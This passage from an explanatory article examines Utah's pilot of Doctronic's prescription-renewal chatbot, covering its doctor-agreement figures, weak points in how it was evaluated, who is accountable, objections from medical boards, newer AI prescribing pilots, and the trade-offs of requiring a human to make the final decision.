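In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who thought nearly a third of these referrals were overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

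A second doctor looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. Because the second doctor reviewed only disagreements, the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The company could have gotten a fairer number by also sending a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information its software had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about a new symptom, the doctor might have approved the renewal for the same reason the software did. The doctors may also have deferred to the software's recommendation, as doctors did in the experiments with planted errors. The state has since begun an independent review. In a stronger test, an outside doctor would interview some patients again without seeing the software's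 recommendation.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It rated the disagreements between the software and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to mislead the software found weaknesses. The state had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited, because it had postponed most measurements of benefit to later phases.

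The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation reports that physician reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but the disagreements may be of different kinds. Two doctors might disagree about whether to order another blood test, while the software might overlook a dangerous drug interaction.

### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

Each renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor. Utah's FAQ presents this doctor as accountable for the renewal and says the licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. But in the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a Doctronic clinician who relies on the software and acts only as the named prescriber. This protection ends if the clinician deals directly with the patient or another health worker.

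The promise is understandable, since it would be unfair to discipline a doctor for a renewal they never saw. But it also means the name on the prescription shows little about who made the decision. An openly automated renewal in the company's name would be more honest, and would avoid the problem of the hospital resident who is blamed for a system they don't control.

Patients keep their right to sue. The FAQ says companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims themselves. They also can't use their terms of service to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. But law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts haven't decided whether a company in this position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

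Patients may also have trouble proving what went wrong. The agreement exempts the software from the usual duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient, although Doctronic promises to log each step of the software's decisions. A patient might need that log to show what the chatbot failed to ask. Utah could give patients an automatic right to it without slowing the service.

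### What the medical bodies object to

Eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April, having learned of it only after it was running. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) adds that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It also objects that agreement between software and doctors does not by itself prove that the software is safe to use alone.

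The state refused to suspend the program. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was approving every renewal in the first phase. That is a good answer to the fear of immediate harm, but the board's letter was about automating renewals, which the first phase is meant to prepare for. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

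How worrying automated renewals are depends partly on how clinicians handle renewals now. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If that is true, a chatbot that always asks about side effects could be more thorough than a doctor approving requests between appointments. The board describes what a clinician should do, but neither the board nor Doctronic has measured how often clinicians in Utah do it.

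A patient's own doctor may have a useful record of past test results and failed treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May discusses whether Doctronic should need access to that record before renewing a prescription. The state's later presentation to the medical board listed better access to health records among its improvements. This would help because doctors and software were both judging cases only from answers to the chatbot's questions.

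It is also unclear whether Utah can authorize the system by itself, because states regulate doctors while the FDA regulates medical devices. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the software meets the FDA's definition of a device. His *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) proposes licensing clinical AI somewhat like doctors, with common national standards, tests of competence and continued supervision. Without common standards, companies could propose their own benchmarks to whichever state is most willing to accept them. Utah officials have to approve the benchmarks, but this doesn't resolve Bressman's concern that the 50 states could each set a different standard. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

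### From renewals to first prescriptions

Doctronic was still in the first phase in July 2026 but expected to move to automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Its agreement ran until October 2026. Utah's FAQ, as of 24 October, says the state can grant up to two 12-month extensions and that continuing the pilot would require a decision by the office.

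Utah has approved similar projects. Legion Health's chatbot can renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs under an agreement signed in March that excludes controlled substances and requires referral of higher-risk cases, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. A third company, August AI, has a renewal pilot.

In October, Utah went beyond prescription renewals by allowing Nolla Health's software to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams from an approved list. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

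A system that diagnoses a condition before prescribing can get the diagnosis wrong as well as the drug, and no earlier clinician has examined the patient for that condition. Even so, a first prescription is not always riskier than a renewal, because a mistake with an acne cream will usually do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner. Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Utah's requirement of a separate agreement for each product helps limit this, but the state also had about 40 new proposals to evaluate, and careful clinical review takes time.

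### What a strict final-decision rule would have prevented

The best argument for autonomy is that a human decision may come too late or not at all. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure medicine on a Friday night may be safer with an automated renewal than with an appointment in three weeks. For that patient, the automated system should be compared with the wait, not with a careful doctor who is available immediately.

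Software can also be more consistent. The hundredth patient of the day gets the same questions as the first, and the software doesn't rush at the end of a shift. But it can repeat a mistake just as consistently. A tired doctor might miss one dangerous drug interaction, whereas a faulty rule could approve the same interaction for everyone who takes both drugs. If someone notices the error, the company can correct the rule for all of them at once.

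The systems that act alone mostly automate reassuring answers. The eye test tells patients to come back in a year, ChestLink reports normal chest X-rays, DERM discharges people with harmless moles, and Doctronic continues a treatment. Doubtful or worrying cases go to a person. Automating the reassuring answers saves the most work because they are common, and it means software doesn't refuse care or order a dangerous procedure.

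Insurers and immigration departments divide the work in a similar way, but a wrong approval there usually costs the institution money or lets in someone who should have been refused. In medicine, wrong reassurance harms the patient, who has no refusal to contest. Referring doubtful cases can't protect these patients either, because the software did not classify their cases as doubtful. They depend on audits that include people with normal results and on later checks of which patients became ill.

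Patients may not know that a system is acting without a clinician. In Utah, they must acknowledge that they are dealing with AI before requesting a prescription renewal, and they can choose a doctor instead. Someone who has a chest X-ray will usually assume that a person looked at it. In Europe, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions might apply if clearing an X-ray counts as a decision that significantly affects the patient. Telling patients would be sensible in any case. A hospital that offers a human reading on request should also make sure that patients who choose it don't have to wait months.

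A strict final-decision rule would have affected these systems very differently. It would have allowed MASAI, which cut readings by 44%. It would have required a person to read the retinal photographs, which might have caught some of the 25 missed patients but would have delayed results for the other 794 and discouraged clinics without access to a reader from using the system. It would also have required a radiologist to check all 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared. That would have been little extra work for a chance to find the 10 abnormal ones, although the radiologist might have missed some of them too.

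The rule would have changed nothing in Utah by July 2026, because doctors were still approving every renewal, but it would stop the program from moving past that first phase. Patients could still apply through the chatbot at any hour and answer its thorough questions, but each renewal would have to wait for a doctor. If that doctor took one minute per case, 100,000 renewals a year would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time job. A company with Doctronic's ambitions could afford that, but one minute may not be long enough for the doctor to notice that the chatbot left out a question.
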